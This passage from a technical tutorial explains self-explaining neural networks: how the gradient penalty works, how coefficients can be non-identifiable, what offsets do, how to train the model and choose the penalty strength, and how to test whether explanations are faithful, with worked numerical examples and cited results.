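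The formula J_θ(x)ᵀh(x) weights the change in each coefficient by the value of its concept. In the digit classifier, the closed loop had a value of 0.1, so changes in its coefficient count at a tenth of their size. If the value were 0, the coefficient could change at any rate without raising the penalty. The penalty is therefore weakest for concepts absent from the input, although a reader would use their coefficients to judge what would happen if those concepts appeared.

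The penalty discourages the bypass through the coefficient network. Suppose a model has one concept, h = x₁ + x₂, and the coefficient θ = 1 + x₁ − x₂. At (2, 1), the concept is 3, the coefficient is 2 and the output is 6. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves the concept at 3 but increases the coefficient and the output. The penalty is ‖3·(1, −1)‖, or about 4.2, which equals the rate at which the output rises in that direction. In general, the penalty is at least as large as the rate at which the output changes in any direction that leaves every concept unchanged. For a model whose only concept equals 1 everywhere, Jₕ is zero and the penalty is the size of the output's whole gradient.

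### One function, many sets of coefficients

Without a penalty, the coefficients can be almost anything. Let the concepts be the raw features, so that Jₕ is the identity and the penalty is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. The function f = x₁ + x₂ has the obvious coefficients (1, 1). But (1 + x₂)x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂ is the same function, since the two products x₁x₂ cancel. At (2, 3) the two versions look like this:

| Coefficients | Values at (2, 3) | Contributions | Output | Penalty |
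|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 5 | 0 |
| (1 + x₂, 1 − x₁) | (4, −1) | 8 and −3 | 5 | √13 ≈ 3.6 |

The two explanations even give x₂ different signs. Both versions make the same prediction at every input, so no amount of data could distinguish them by prediction error. Adding to θ(x) any vector perpendicular to x leaves the output unchanged, so there are many more such versions. With 20 features, the coefficients at each input can vary in 19 independent directions without changing the output.

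Statisticians call coefficients identifiable if only one set of them is compatible with the model's predictions. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "severely underdetermined" for the lack of identifiability in IMN, a model with the form of a SENN with raw features and an added offset. In their example the true function is x₁ + 3x₂. At (2, 4), the network can produce the coefficients 7 and 0 instead of 1 and 3, because both pairs give the output 14.

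IMN's training loss includes an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is meant to keep explanations short. Hammer and colleagues argue that it makes the problem worse by pushing the whole prediction into one coefficient. Their example does not quite show this, because 7 and 0 have a larger sum than 1 and 3. But without an offset, the coefficients that produce 14 with the smallest sum are 0 and 3.5, which are also wrong. The L1 penalty favours the feature with the largest value, whatever its real effect.

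The gradient penalty removes this ambiguity when the concepts are raw features. It is zero only if θ(x) equals ∇f(x), and f has only one gradient at each point where it is differentiable. For the coefficients 7 and 0, the penalty would be ‖(6, −3)‖, or about 6.7.

A good starting point can have a similar effect. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (Zakrisson and Lindholm, 2024) computes the coefficients with decision trees instead of a neural network. It starts from a generalized linear model and adds trees to a coefficient only while they reduce the error on held-out data. If the data come from x₁ + x₂, the starting coefficients (1, 1) already fit, so moving towards (1 + x₂, 1 − x₁) would not reduce the error. However, this depends on fitting the linear model first, and the method does not compare the coefficients with the model's slopes.

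### Functions that cannot avoid the penalty

For some functions, no choice of coefficients brings the penalty to zero. With one raw feature and no offset, the only possible coefficient is f(x)/x. If f = x², the coefficient is x, so at x = 3 the coefficient is 3, the slope is 6 and the penalty is 3. The network can lower the penalty only by predicting something other than x², and the penalty strength λ determines how much accuracy it loses by doing so. A constant output is also penalized. If f is always 5, the coefficient is 5/x and the slope is 0, so at x = 2 the penalty is 2.5.

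The penalty is zero only if θ(x) = ∇f(x). Since f(x) = θ(x)·x, this also requires f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, this equation holds everywhere only if f(tx) = t·f(x) for every positive t, so doubling every feature must double the output. The function x² fails because doubling x quadruples it.

A nonlinear function can pass this test. One example is the distance from the origin, √(x₁² + x₂²), which doubles when both features double. At (3, 4), its value is 5 and its gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Using the gradient as the coefficients gives contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. At (4, 3), the coefficients are (0.8, 0.6). The coefficients change between inputs, but their changes cancel in the sum J_θ(x)ᵀh(x), so the penalty is zero.

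An ordinary coefficient network is even more restricted, because the coefficients it outputs change continuously with the input. If f(tx) = t·f(x), then f(x) = f(tx)/t = θ(tx)·x. As t shrinks towards 0, θ(tx) approaches θ(0), so f(x) = θ(0)·x, which is a linear model with fixed coefficients. The distance function is an exception only because its coefficients jump at the origin. A continuous coefficient network on raw features with zero penalty everywhere would therefore be a linear regression. Actual training applies the penalty only at the training inputs and balances it against prediction error, so the fitted model can still be nonlinear.

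When the concepts are learned, the encoder can learn h = x², and then the coefficient can be 1 everywhere and the penalty is zero. The same holds for any function, as long as one concept computes the entire prediction. The penalty can thus move complexity from the coefficients into the concepts, where the penalty does nothing to keep the model readable. This is a reason to keep the concept encoder small or to train it on labels.

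### What an offset does

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say their formula omits an "offset function". The wording matters because a constant offset has very different effects from one that varies with the input.

Without a constant offset, the model outputs 0 whenever all features are 0. Builders usually rescale features to have a mean of 0, so an average case would always score 0. Adding a constant fixes this and leaves the penalty unchanged, because the gradient of a constant is 0.

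If the offset b(x) can vary freely, the conflict between accuracy and the penalty disappears, because the model can represent any differentiable function f exactly by setting θ(x) = ∇f(x) and b(x) = f(x) − ∇f(x)·x. For x², this gives a coefficient of 2x and an offset of −x². At x = 3, the coefficient is 6, which matches the slope, and the contribution is 18. The offset of −9 brings the output back to 9. The line 6x − 9 is the tangent to the curve at x = 3, and the offset is where it crosses the vertical axis. The penalty is now zero, but the explanation leaves out an offset half the size of the contribution, and this offset changes with the input, reaching −16 at x = 4.

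Interactions between features show the problem more clearly. Hammer and colleagues tested their method on 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. At (2, 3), this function equals 12 and its slopes are 4 and 3, so the contributions are 8 and 9. Both contributions include the whole interaction x₁x₂ = 6, so the offset, 1 − 6 = −5, subtracts the extra copy. They acknowledge that their coefficients make interactions hard to untangle and suggest using methods from cooperative game theory to divide the interactions fairly among the features.

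A free offset without any gradient penalty is worse, because it can absorb the whole prediction. In the same experiment, IMN was trained on 2,000 noisy points from this function. At one test input, the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905, but IMN's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, and its offset of 0.593 was almost the entire output. A reader would have concluded that neither feature mattered, even though the mean squared error on the test data was 0.0115, close to the minimum of 0.01 set by the noise.

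The L1 penalty probably explains this. It included the offset, and most feature values in the experiment were smaller than 1 in magnitude, so producing a given output through a feature takes a larger coefficient than producing it through the offset. When Hammer and colleagues added a penalty based on nearby points, the coefficients became 0.656 and 0.913 and the test error was 0.0118. With a different network architecture, the coefficients were much better to begin with, at 0.488 and 0.702. These results come from one input and one random seed, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

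Zakrisson and Lindholm instead keep the offset constant, so that the coefficients capture as much of the structure as possible. For x², a constant offset of 0 brings back the coefficient of 3. The contribution of 9 now accounts for the whole output, but the coefficient is half the slope. Builders have to choose between coefficients that are correct slopes and contributions that add up, because only functions that scale in proportion to their input, apart from a constant, allow both. A constant offset suits readers who want to know what made up a score. Readers who want to know what a small change in the input would do need coefficients that match the slopes, and they should also see the offset if it varies.

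The same choice arises in recent models without a coefficient network. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a large pretrained model to find the training rows most similar to a new row. They fit a linear correction to those rows, add it to a linear model shared by the whole data set and predict with the result. The feature contributions add up to the class score only when combined with a baseline that differs from row to row. The paper warns that these contributions don't show how the features influenced the choice of similar rows or the fitted coefficients. In a SENN, the gradient penalty measures this influence of the features on the coefficients.

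### Zero penalty with coefficients that jump

Coefficients can match the slopes perfectly and still be unstable. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ when x₁ is larger and x₂ when x₂ is larger. If the coefficients are (1, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second, the penalty is zero everywhere except at a tie, where the function has no gradient. The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are about 0.014 apart, but their coefficients are about 1.4 apart, so the explanation changes 100 times as much as the input. Property P3, which requires the coefficients to change no faster than some multiple of the concepts, therefore fails at the tie.

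ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants usually added to each unit's weighted sum) behave in the same way. Doubling the input doubles the value of every unit, including the output. Between the points where a unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function with no constant, so its gradient times its input equals its output. If we use the gradient as the coefficients, the small network from the comparison of post hoc methods, 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has the form of a SENN and a penalty of zero. Yet between (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) its coefficients change 300 times as much as the input. A black box of this type can satisfy the gradient penalty without being trained to do so.

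The coefficients of a continuous network can't jump, but they can change very quickly. Suppose they move from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at a steady rate as x₁ − x₂ rises from −w/2 to w/2. Inside this strip the penalty is √2·|x₁ − x₂|/w, which is at most 0.71 for any w, and outside it the penalty is zero. If w falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the coefficients change ten times as fast inside the strip, but the average penalty falls to about a tenth because the strip contains about a tenth as many inputs.

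In experiments by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, explanations were more stable with the penalty than without it, probably because making the coefficients change more slowly is often the easiest way to reduce J_θ(x)ᵀh(x). The penalty doesn't guarantee this, so stability needs a separate test, such as an estimate of the largest change in the coefficients near each input.

### Redundant concepts

When the concepts are not the raw features, zero penalty may not determine the coefficients. Suppose a model receives the same length in metres, h₁, and in centimetres, h₂ = 100h₁, and predicts 3h₁. The coefficients (3, 0), (0, 0.03) and (−97, 1) all give this prediction, the last because −97 + 100 = 3. All three sets are constant, so they have zero penalty. For a length of 2 metres, the last set gives contributions of −194 and 200.

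More generally, suppose a weighted sum of the concepts, with weights that aren't all zero, has a value of zero and a gradient of zero at an input. We can then add its weights to the coefficients there without changing the output or the penalty. In the example, 100h₁ − h₂ is such a sum at every input. Nearly redundant concepts cause nearly the same problem, because large opposite shifts in their coefficients have little effect on the prediction error or the penalty.

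Before trusting any coefficients, a builder can check for this by putting the concepts on a common scale, adding the concept values to Jₕ(x) as an extra column, and computing the singular values of the resulting matrix at a sample of inputs. If a singular value is zero, the coefficients at that input are undetermined, and if one is very small, they are poorly determined. Removing or merging concepts is usually the simplest remedy.

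*LiD-GLM* (2026) combines a generalized linear model with a deep network, so either part could represent the same effect. To make the split unique, it uses orthogonalisation, which removes from the network whatever the linear part can express. On data about cars, the resulting linear coefficients were fairly similar to those of a plain linear model, although training could have changed them. The validation loss was 2.38, compared with 2.70 for the plain model.

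Correlated raw features create a different ambiguity. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training row, then 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ fit the data equally well. Each is a linear function with zero penalty and a unique set of coefficients, but their outputs differ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. The data therefore don't determine the function itself, and the only real fix is to use data in which x₁ and x₂ vary separately.

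### How far from the input a gradient holds

A gradient describes a function in an infinitely small neighbourhood, but people want to know what happens after a change they can make. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to SENNs and other gradient-based methods in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. A tangent depends only on the function and the point, so users can't adjust it to a larger or smaller neighbourhood. They plot a wavy curve whose tangents at 0.4 and 0.5 point in completely different directions, while a line fitted to the whole range follows the general trend.

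The function x + 0.1·sin(100x) has the same problem in an extreme form. It stays within 0.1 of the straight line x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Neither of these slopes would help someone predict the effect of raising x by 1.

One possible reply is that this objection assumes a fixed curve, whereas the gradient penalty changes the function during training. Without a varying offset, the coefficient of the rippled function near x = 1 is f(x)/x, which lies between about 0.9 and 1.1. The slope is far from this at most inputs, so the penalty is large, and removing the ripple would reduce it. The reply fails if the offset can vary freely, because the coefficients can then follow the slope from −9 to 11 without any penalty.

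Suppose the concepts are raw features and we use the coefficients at x₀ to predict the output at x, a distance r away. If the penalty is at most p along the line between the two points, and the coefficients there differ from θ(x₀) by at most d, then the prediction error is at most r·(p + d). With r = 0.5, p = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the error is at most 0.15.

Training with the gradient penalty lowers p only at the training inputs and does not directly limit d. For max(x₁, x₂), applying the coefficients (1, 0) from (2, 1) to the input (1, 2) gives 1, but the true output is 2. The objection therefore holds for changes large enough to reach inputs with different coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola originally wanted the gradient to stay close to θ(x₀) throughout a neighbourhood of x₀, but their penalty compares the two only at x₀.

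Plumb and colleagues propose a penalty that covers a neighbourhood of chosen size. During training, their method samples points around each input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points and penalises the mean squared error of the fit. It works for any differentiable network, but the computation needed for the full version grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

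Hammer and colleagues skip the separate linear fit for models that compute their own coefficients. They avoid exact gradients because the gradient of a flexible network may reflect tiny fluctuations instead of the broader trend, and because training on gradients requires second derivatives, which take time and memory to compute. Their method picks a training example, chooses neighbours with the same class or a similar target value, and creates new points at random positions on the lines between the example and its neighbours. It then applies the example's coefficients and offset to each new point and penalises the squared difference from the model's output there.

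This penalty also discourages the misleading coefficients of x₁ + x₂. At (2, 3) they are (4, −1), which predict 4·3 − 3 = 9 at the neighbouring point (3, 3). The true output is 6, so the squared error is 9. The penalty discourages jumps in the coefficients much less. Between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), the coefficients of max(x₁, x₂) flip, but the squared error is only 0.0001 because the output is almost the same with either set of coefficients. In classification, neighbours from the same class may rarely lie on opposite sides of the boundary between classes, so the penalty may miss changes in the coefficients there, where they could matter most.

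### Penalties that shrink gradients or smooth coefficients

Several other methods also add a term for gradients or coefficients to the training loss, but for different purposes. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted small changes in the input to leave the output unchanged, so that a network would do better on new data. Their method is called double backpropagation because it differentiates the loss with respect to the inputs and then differentiates the result with respect to the weights. The gradient penalty of a SENN requires the same two rounds of differentiation.

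Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a gradient penalty to protect image classifiers from small input changes designed to fool them. Their loss is H + λ‖∇ₓH‖², where H is the cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers. This penalty pushes the gradient of H toward zero, whereas the SENN penalty pushes the gradient of the model's output toward θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x), which may be large. For example, a SENN that predicts 10x with a fixed coefficient of 10 has a gradient penalty of zero, although its output is very sensitive to x.

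Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a selective penalty that shrinks the gradient only for features an expert has marked as irrelevant to an example. If the expert marks every feature, the penalty shrinks all the gradients. Ross did not push the gradients of relevant features upwards, because they should often be small far from the boundary between classes and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. The SENN penalty doesn't require this knowledge, since it compares the gradient with the model's own coefficients. The drawback is that training can reduce the gap either by correcting the coefficients or by changing the function.

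*Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) uses a smoothness penalty that contains no gradients. One time series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future. The paper's model, GVAR, is a SENN that predicts the next values of all the series from their past values. Its coefficients form a table for each time step and lag, with one entry for the influence of each series on every other series.

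GVAR's loss adds two terms to the squared prediction error. One shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so that series without influence get small values. The other replaces the gradient penalty and averages ‖Ψₜ₊₁ − Ψₜ‖² over time, where Ψₜ contains all the coefficients at time t. If this term is zero, the coefficients are the same at every time step in the training data, and the model acts as a linear one on that data.

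Three simple cases show how the quantities behind these penalties differ. The first two number columns refer to the starting input.

| Model and step | Gradient penalty | Size of the output's gradient | Change in coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x with coefficient 10, from x = 1 to 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Constant 5 with coefficient 5/x, from x = 2 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| max(x₁, x₂), from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

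Requiring smooth coefficients is a stronger condition than requiring a small gradient penalty. The penalty ‖J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)‖ can't exceed the size of J_θ(x) times the size of h(x), so coefficients that change slowly in every direction keep it small as long as the concept values are moderate. But a small penalty doesn't guarantee smooth coefficients, as max(x₁, x₂) shows. GVAR's penalty also takes less compute because it needs no derivatives with respect to the input. However, it compares only consecutive time steps, so it doesn't constrain how the coefficients change in directions in which the series never moved. Data without a natural order, such as patient records, would need some other rule for choosing which inputs to compare.

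Marcinkevičs and Vogt varied the strength of both added terms and measured how well GVAR recovered known causal links. On simulated brain-imaging data, both terms improved recovery considerably. On the Lorenz 96 system, a standard set of equations for testing such methods, shrinking the coefficients helped most and moderate smoothing helped somewhat.

They also simulated 20 species of predators and prey, in which prey increase the number of predators and predators reduce the number of prey. GVAR's coefficients identified positive effects with a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correct positives and correct negatives) of 0.93 and negative effects with 1.00. A linear model scored 0.85 and 0.78. The signs of GVAR's coefficients were therefore informative in this system, where the researchers knew the true effects. The sizes of the coefficients may still differ from the model's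 slopes, since neither the smoothness penalty nor these scores measure that difference.

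## Training the model and setting the penalty strength

Training a SENN uses ordinary gradient descent, but each step also differentiates the model's output with respect to the input to compute the gradient penalty. The builder has to choose the penalty strength λ.

### One training step

For each batch of labelled examples, the training loop does the following:

1. Run the concept encoder and the coefficient network on each input x to get h(x) and θ(x), with derivative tracking switched on for x as well as for the weights.
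2. Add up the contributions to get the scores f(x), and compute the prediction error L_y. If the model learns its concepts, compute the reconstruction and sparsity terms too.
3. Differentiate the scores with respect to x to get ∇ₓf(x), and keep a record of this calculation.
4. Differentiate the concepts with respect to x to get Jₕ(x), and multiply to get θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x). With raw features as concepts, this is simply θ(x).
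5. Take the norm of the difference for each example and average over the batch to get L_θ.
6. Differentiate the total loss, L_y + λL_θ plus any concept terms, with respect to all the weights.
7. Update the weights.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.0002. The sample settings in *A review with extensions* use the same rate, with batches of 200 examples and 100 epochs.

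A model with one weight illustrates step 6. Let θ(x) = wx, so that f(x) = wx², and take w = 1.5 and a training example with x = 2 and y = 8. The coefficient θ(x) is 3 and the output is 6, so the squared error is 4. The slope of f is 2wx = 6, so the penalty is 6 − 3 = 3. The derivative with respect to w is −16 for the squared error and 2 for the penalty. With λ = 1, the derivative of the total loss is −14, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves w to 1.64. Without the penalty, w would have moved to 1.66.

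The rate of +2 is the derivative of the slope with respect to w, which is 2x = 4, minus the derivative of the coefficient, which is x = 2. The 4 is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weight, and step 3 has to keep a record so that the software can calculate it. In PyTorch, the setting for this is `create_graph=True`. TorchGAN, a library for generative adversarial networks, uses the same setting for a different gradient penalty. Without this setting, the software treats the slope as the fixed number 6 and calculates a rate of −2 instead of +2, so the penalty pushes w in the wrong direction.

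Several other mistakes produce no error message. TorchGAN's code takes a single norm over the whole batch. In a SENN this would tie the penalty to the batch size. If each of 200 examples has a gap of 1, the average is 1 but the norm over the batch is about 14. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using the other examples in the batch, makes one example's output depend on another's input, so the gradients can no longer be separated by example. In a ReLU coefficient network, the penalty gives no training signal to the bias terms, because they affect the slopes only by switching units on or off. A smooth activation function avoids this.

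Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't specify the norm in their formula. Marcinkevičs and Vogt use the unsquared Euclidean norm. It can also be squared, but that turns a gap of 0.1 into 0.01, so a λ tuned for one version doesn't suit the other.

### What the extra derivatives cost

One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs, so the number of passes grows with the number of outputs. On MNIST, with ten classes and five concepts, steps 3 and 4 take 15 backward passes before the usual one in step 6. In the PyTorch forum discussion *How to Penalize Norm of End-to-End Jacobian*, a user whose networks had about 1,000 outputs expected this approach to be far too slow.

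Adding inputs mainly increases memory use. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With 1,000 classes, the Jacobian of the scores has about 150 million entries, or 600 megabytes for each image at the usual 32-bit precision. The software also has to store the intermediate results of the first differentiation until it has finished the second.

For a plain sum, the product rule reduces the difference in step 5 to J_θ(x)ᵀh(x). Software can compute this with one backward pass per class, using the concept values as weights. That takes 10 passes on MNIST instead of 15 and avoids building Jₕ. The concept values must stay connected to the encoder, or the encoder will receive no gradient from the penalty.

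Penalising only the correct class reduces the work to one pass, but it leaves the coefficients for the other classes unrestrained, which undermines any explanation of why the model chose a 7 and not a 1. Another one-pass method is to give each class a random sign, add up the signed scores and penalise the squared gap of that sum. This estimate of the full penalty is right on average but adds noise to training. For example, if two classes have gaps of 3 and 1 in a single feature, the signed sum of the gaps is 4 or 2 in size, and its square is 16 or 4. The average square is 10, which equals the full penalty of 3² + 1².

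### Scores, not probabilities

The penalty should use the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Take a two-class model with one feature, x, and a fixed coefficient of 2, so that the score is 2x. This model is linear, and the slope of its score equals the coefficient, so the penalty on the score is zero. But at x = 0 the probability is 0.5 and its slope is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which is 1.5 below the coefficient. At x = 2 the probability is 0.98 and its slope is 0.04, so the gap is 1.96. Training could remove these gaps only by shrinking the coefficient to zero. Log-probabilities have a similar problem, with a gap of 1 at x = 0.

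Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive the penalty for the score, so anyone who reuses their public code, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, should check that the code doesn't apply a softmax between the sum and the penalty. Two tests catch this and most other mistakes. If all coefficients are held constant, the penalty must be zero at every input. If the concepts are x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ and their coefficients are 2 and 2 + x₁, the penalty must be 3 at (3, 1).

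### How much accuracy the penalty takes away

The 2018 paper and its reproduction give these accuracies on test data:

| Data | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SENN, λ = 0 | 99.11% |
| MNIST | SENN used for the published explanations | 99.03% |
| MNIST | SENN, λ = 1 | 98.7% |
| MNIST | SENN, reproduction | 98.9% |
| COMPAS | SENN, default settings | 82.02% |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 78.54% |
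| COMPAS | SENN, reproduction | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SENN, default settings | 78.56% |

Only the MNIST rows show the effect of λ. On the 10,000 test images, the model makes 89 errors without the penalty and about 130 at λ = 1, the strongest setting Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. The model with 99.03% accuracy makes eight more errors than the one without a penalty, a difference that a new random seed could easily produce.

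On COMPAS, input-dependent coefficients gain 3.5 percentage points in accuracy over fixed ones, but the paper gives no black-box accuracy to show how much the SENN gave up. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had also removed examples whose label disagreed with at least 80% of otherwise identical cases, which makes the task easier for both models. On CIFAR-10, they call 78.56% accuracy "on par" for regularised models of that size, though much larger networks had passed 95% two years earlier.

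"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" varies the penalty strength λ on COMPAS and on a breast cancer data set, and reports a trade-off between accuracy and stable explanations. Surprisingly, the penalty often raised accuracy. The paper's likely explanation is that the penalty also acts as a general regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting noise in the training data.

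Omar Elbaghdadi, Aman Hussain, Christoph Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov carried out the reproduction at the University of Amsterdam in 2020. Their accuracies were close to the originals, 0.1 to 0.2 points lower for the two best MNIST models and 1.1 points lower on COMPAS. But they found that enforcing stable explanations reduced accuracy more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported. Gandini and Genoni reused the Amsterdam code in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a course project at the University of Trento. They also reached 98.9% on MNIST, but judged the SENN's explanations not meaningful.

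These benchmarks are old and easy. MNIST dates from the 1990s, and almost any convolutional network classifies about 99% of it correctly, so the penalty is unlikely to lower accuracy noticeably. The loss of accuracy will probably be different on a harder task, and the builder needs to measure it there.

### A recent case: choosing mobile connections

Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) applied SENNs to a control problem in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*. In their simulation, three moving phones connect to or disconnect from three base stations. Each phone observes 13 numbers, such as signal strengths and the load on each station, and the reward measures the quality of the connections. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, so a reward-based objective replaces L_y. The SENN used the 13 observations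 as its concepts and chose the actions. An ordinary network estimated future rewards, but it was used only during training, so it didn't need to be readable.

With λ = 0.001, the results over 15 test episodes were:

| Policy | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 1.803 ± 0.247 | 1.890 |
| SENN | 1.805 ± 0.200 | 1.807 |
| SENN with a constant offset | 1.780 ± 0.239 | 1.799 |
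| Best hand-written rule | 1.428 ± 0.219 | 1.456 |

Nowosadko and colleagues describe the black box as the best performer and attribute the SENN's small deficit to the penalty. The black box does have the highest median, but the SENN's mean is slightly higher. If the ± figures are standard deviations, each mean has a standard error of about 0.06, so the results are too noisy to rank the two networks. Both clearly beat the hand-written rule. The spread is across test episodes, so it doesn't show how much retraining the networks would change the results.

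When Nowosadko and colleagues trained models with different values of λ, returns fell roughly linearly as λ rose. They also report that returns fell as their measure of instability rose. This is odd, because a stronger penalty, which lowered returns, should also make explanations more stable. Their definition of instability may explain the result. Their printed formula divides the change in the model's output by the change in the concepts, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the change in the coefficients instead of the change in output. The model 10x, with a fixed coefficient of 10, has an instability of 10 under the printed formula, although its explanation never changes.

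They also summarised the policy as a whole. For each decision, they took each concept's contribution to the chosen action and subtracted its largest contribution to any other action. For example, if the chosen action is to connect, and signal strength contributes 1.2 to connecting and 0.5 to the next highest action, the result is 0.7. They then grouped decisions with similar results. The groups were more distinct in models with a higher λ, which suggests that the penalty made the policy easier to summarise.

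Averages of these values correlated strongly with gradient times input and with DeepLift, another post hoc method, but weakly at best with a gradient-based version of SHAP. Nowosadko and colleagues treat the strong correlations as validation. But the penalty pushes the coefficients towards the gradient, so the training itself produces some of the agreement with gradient times input. That agreement is better evidence that the penalty worked than that the explanations are right.

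### Choosing λ

Nowosadko and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanations depends strongly on λ and that no single value works for every problem. The best value can differ even for one type of model. For the survival model CoxSE, tuning gave 0.5 on linear data and 0.000003 on quadratic data. Units also matter, because measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the gradient with respect to it 100 times smaller, and so reduces its share of the penalty. A λ from another paper is therefore only a starting point.

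A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Put all features on a common scale. Train a black box of similar size and a SENN with λ = 0, and decide how much accuracy the explanations are worth before seeing any other results.
2. Train SENNs with λ at 0.000001, 0.00001 and so on up to 1, with at least five random seeds for each value.
3. On validation data, measure the accuracy of every model, the faithfulness of its coefficients and their stability for similar inputs.
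4. Plot accuracy against faithfulness and, separately, against stability, with the spread across seeds. Discard every λ that loses more accuracy than step 1 allows.
5. Among the rest, choose the λ with the best explanations. If several are about equally good, take the smallest. Then test the chosen model once on data that played no part in the choice.

It helps to start with two baselines, the black box and the SENN with λ = 0. The difference in their accuracy comes from the concepts and the sum, and only the further drop comes from the penalty. Fixing the acceptable drop early matters because almost any drop is easy to justify afterwards. On the MNIST figures, a limit of 0.2 percentage points rules out λ = 1 but allows the model with 99.03% accuracy, while a limit of 0.5 points allows both, so the choice between them depends on their explanations.

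Accuracy alone can't choose λ, since misleading coefficients can produce exactly the same predictions as good ones. The value of L_θ can't either, because a model can lower it by shrinking its output. In the one-weight model wx², trained only on x = 2 and y = 8, the best weight is w = 2 − λ/16:

| λ | Output | Slope | Coefficient | Penalty | Penalty ÷ slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
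| 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The penalty falls from 4 to 1, but the coefficient is still half the slope and the prediction is now far too low. A real coefficient network can adapt in more ways, but the builder should still record the penalty relative to the size of the gradient.

An over-penalised model fits even its training data badly. Its outputs may cluster around one value, or its coefficients may hardly vary between inputs. With raw features, another sign is accuracy no better than that of a linear or logistic regression, because the coefficient network is adding nothing. With learned concepts, accuracy may stay high while a single concept accounts for most of the prediction.

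An under-penalised model usually predicts well, so its faults appear only in the coefficients. Models trained with different seeds make the same prediction with different coefficients, or a slight change to the input reverses a coefficient's sign. On MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that the model without a penalty produced variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly altered copies of the same digit. A λ of only 0.0002 made the explanations noticeably more stable.

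## Testing whether the coefficients are faithful

A coefficient is faithful if it describes what the model does, but readers can interpret a coefficient in three ways. Someone who sees a coefficient of 4 next to a feature value of 2 may conclude that the feature supplied 8 points of the score (contribution), that one more unit of it would add about 4 points (sensitivity), or that the score would fall by 8 without it (removal). All three are correct in a linear model with fixed coefficients, but in a SENN some can be true while others are false, so each needs its own test.

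### Contribution, sensitivity and removal

The earlier example of x² shows the difference. At x = 3, the version without an offset and the version with a varying one both give 9:

| Version | Coefficient | Slope | Contribution | Fall when x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Varying offset | 6 | 6 | 18 | 9 |

The first version passes the removal test but fails the sensitivity test, and the second does the opposite. The two versions make identical predictions, yet a builder who ran only one of the tests would approve one version and reject the other.

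The test for sensitivity is to raise one feature slightly, run the whole model again, and compare the change in the score, divided by the size of the step, with the coefficient. The test for removal is to set the feature to a reference value, run the whole model again, and compare the fall in the score with the feature's contribution. The only test for the claim about contribution is to check arithmetically that the contributions and any offset add up to the score. Every SENN with a plain sum passes this test because the model computes the score that way.

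Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out when such measures agree. They compare occlusion, which sets one concept to zero, with insertion and with gradient times input. All three give the same contributions if the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, but they can differ if the output is nonlinear in the concepts. In a SENN, the three agree only to the extent that the coefficients stay constant.

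### The removal test of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by removing one feature at a time, recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlating these falls with the scores in the explanation. They did this on several UCI data sets for LIME, SHAP and a SENN with raw features, and on MNIST for a SENN with learned concepts. The paper shows the correlations in a chart but gives no numbers for them in the text, and it presents SENN as doing better on the paper's measures.

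Removing a feature from an ordinary image classifier is awkward because someone has to decide whether a missing pixel is black, grey or average. In a SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the feature's coefficient to zero. They consider this more reliable, and it also works for learned concepts.

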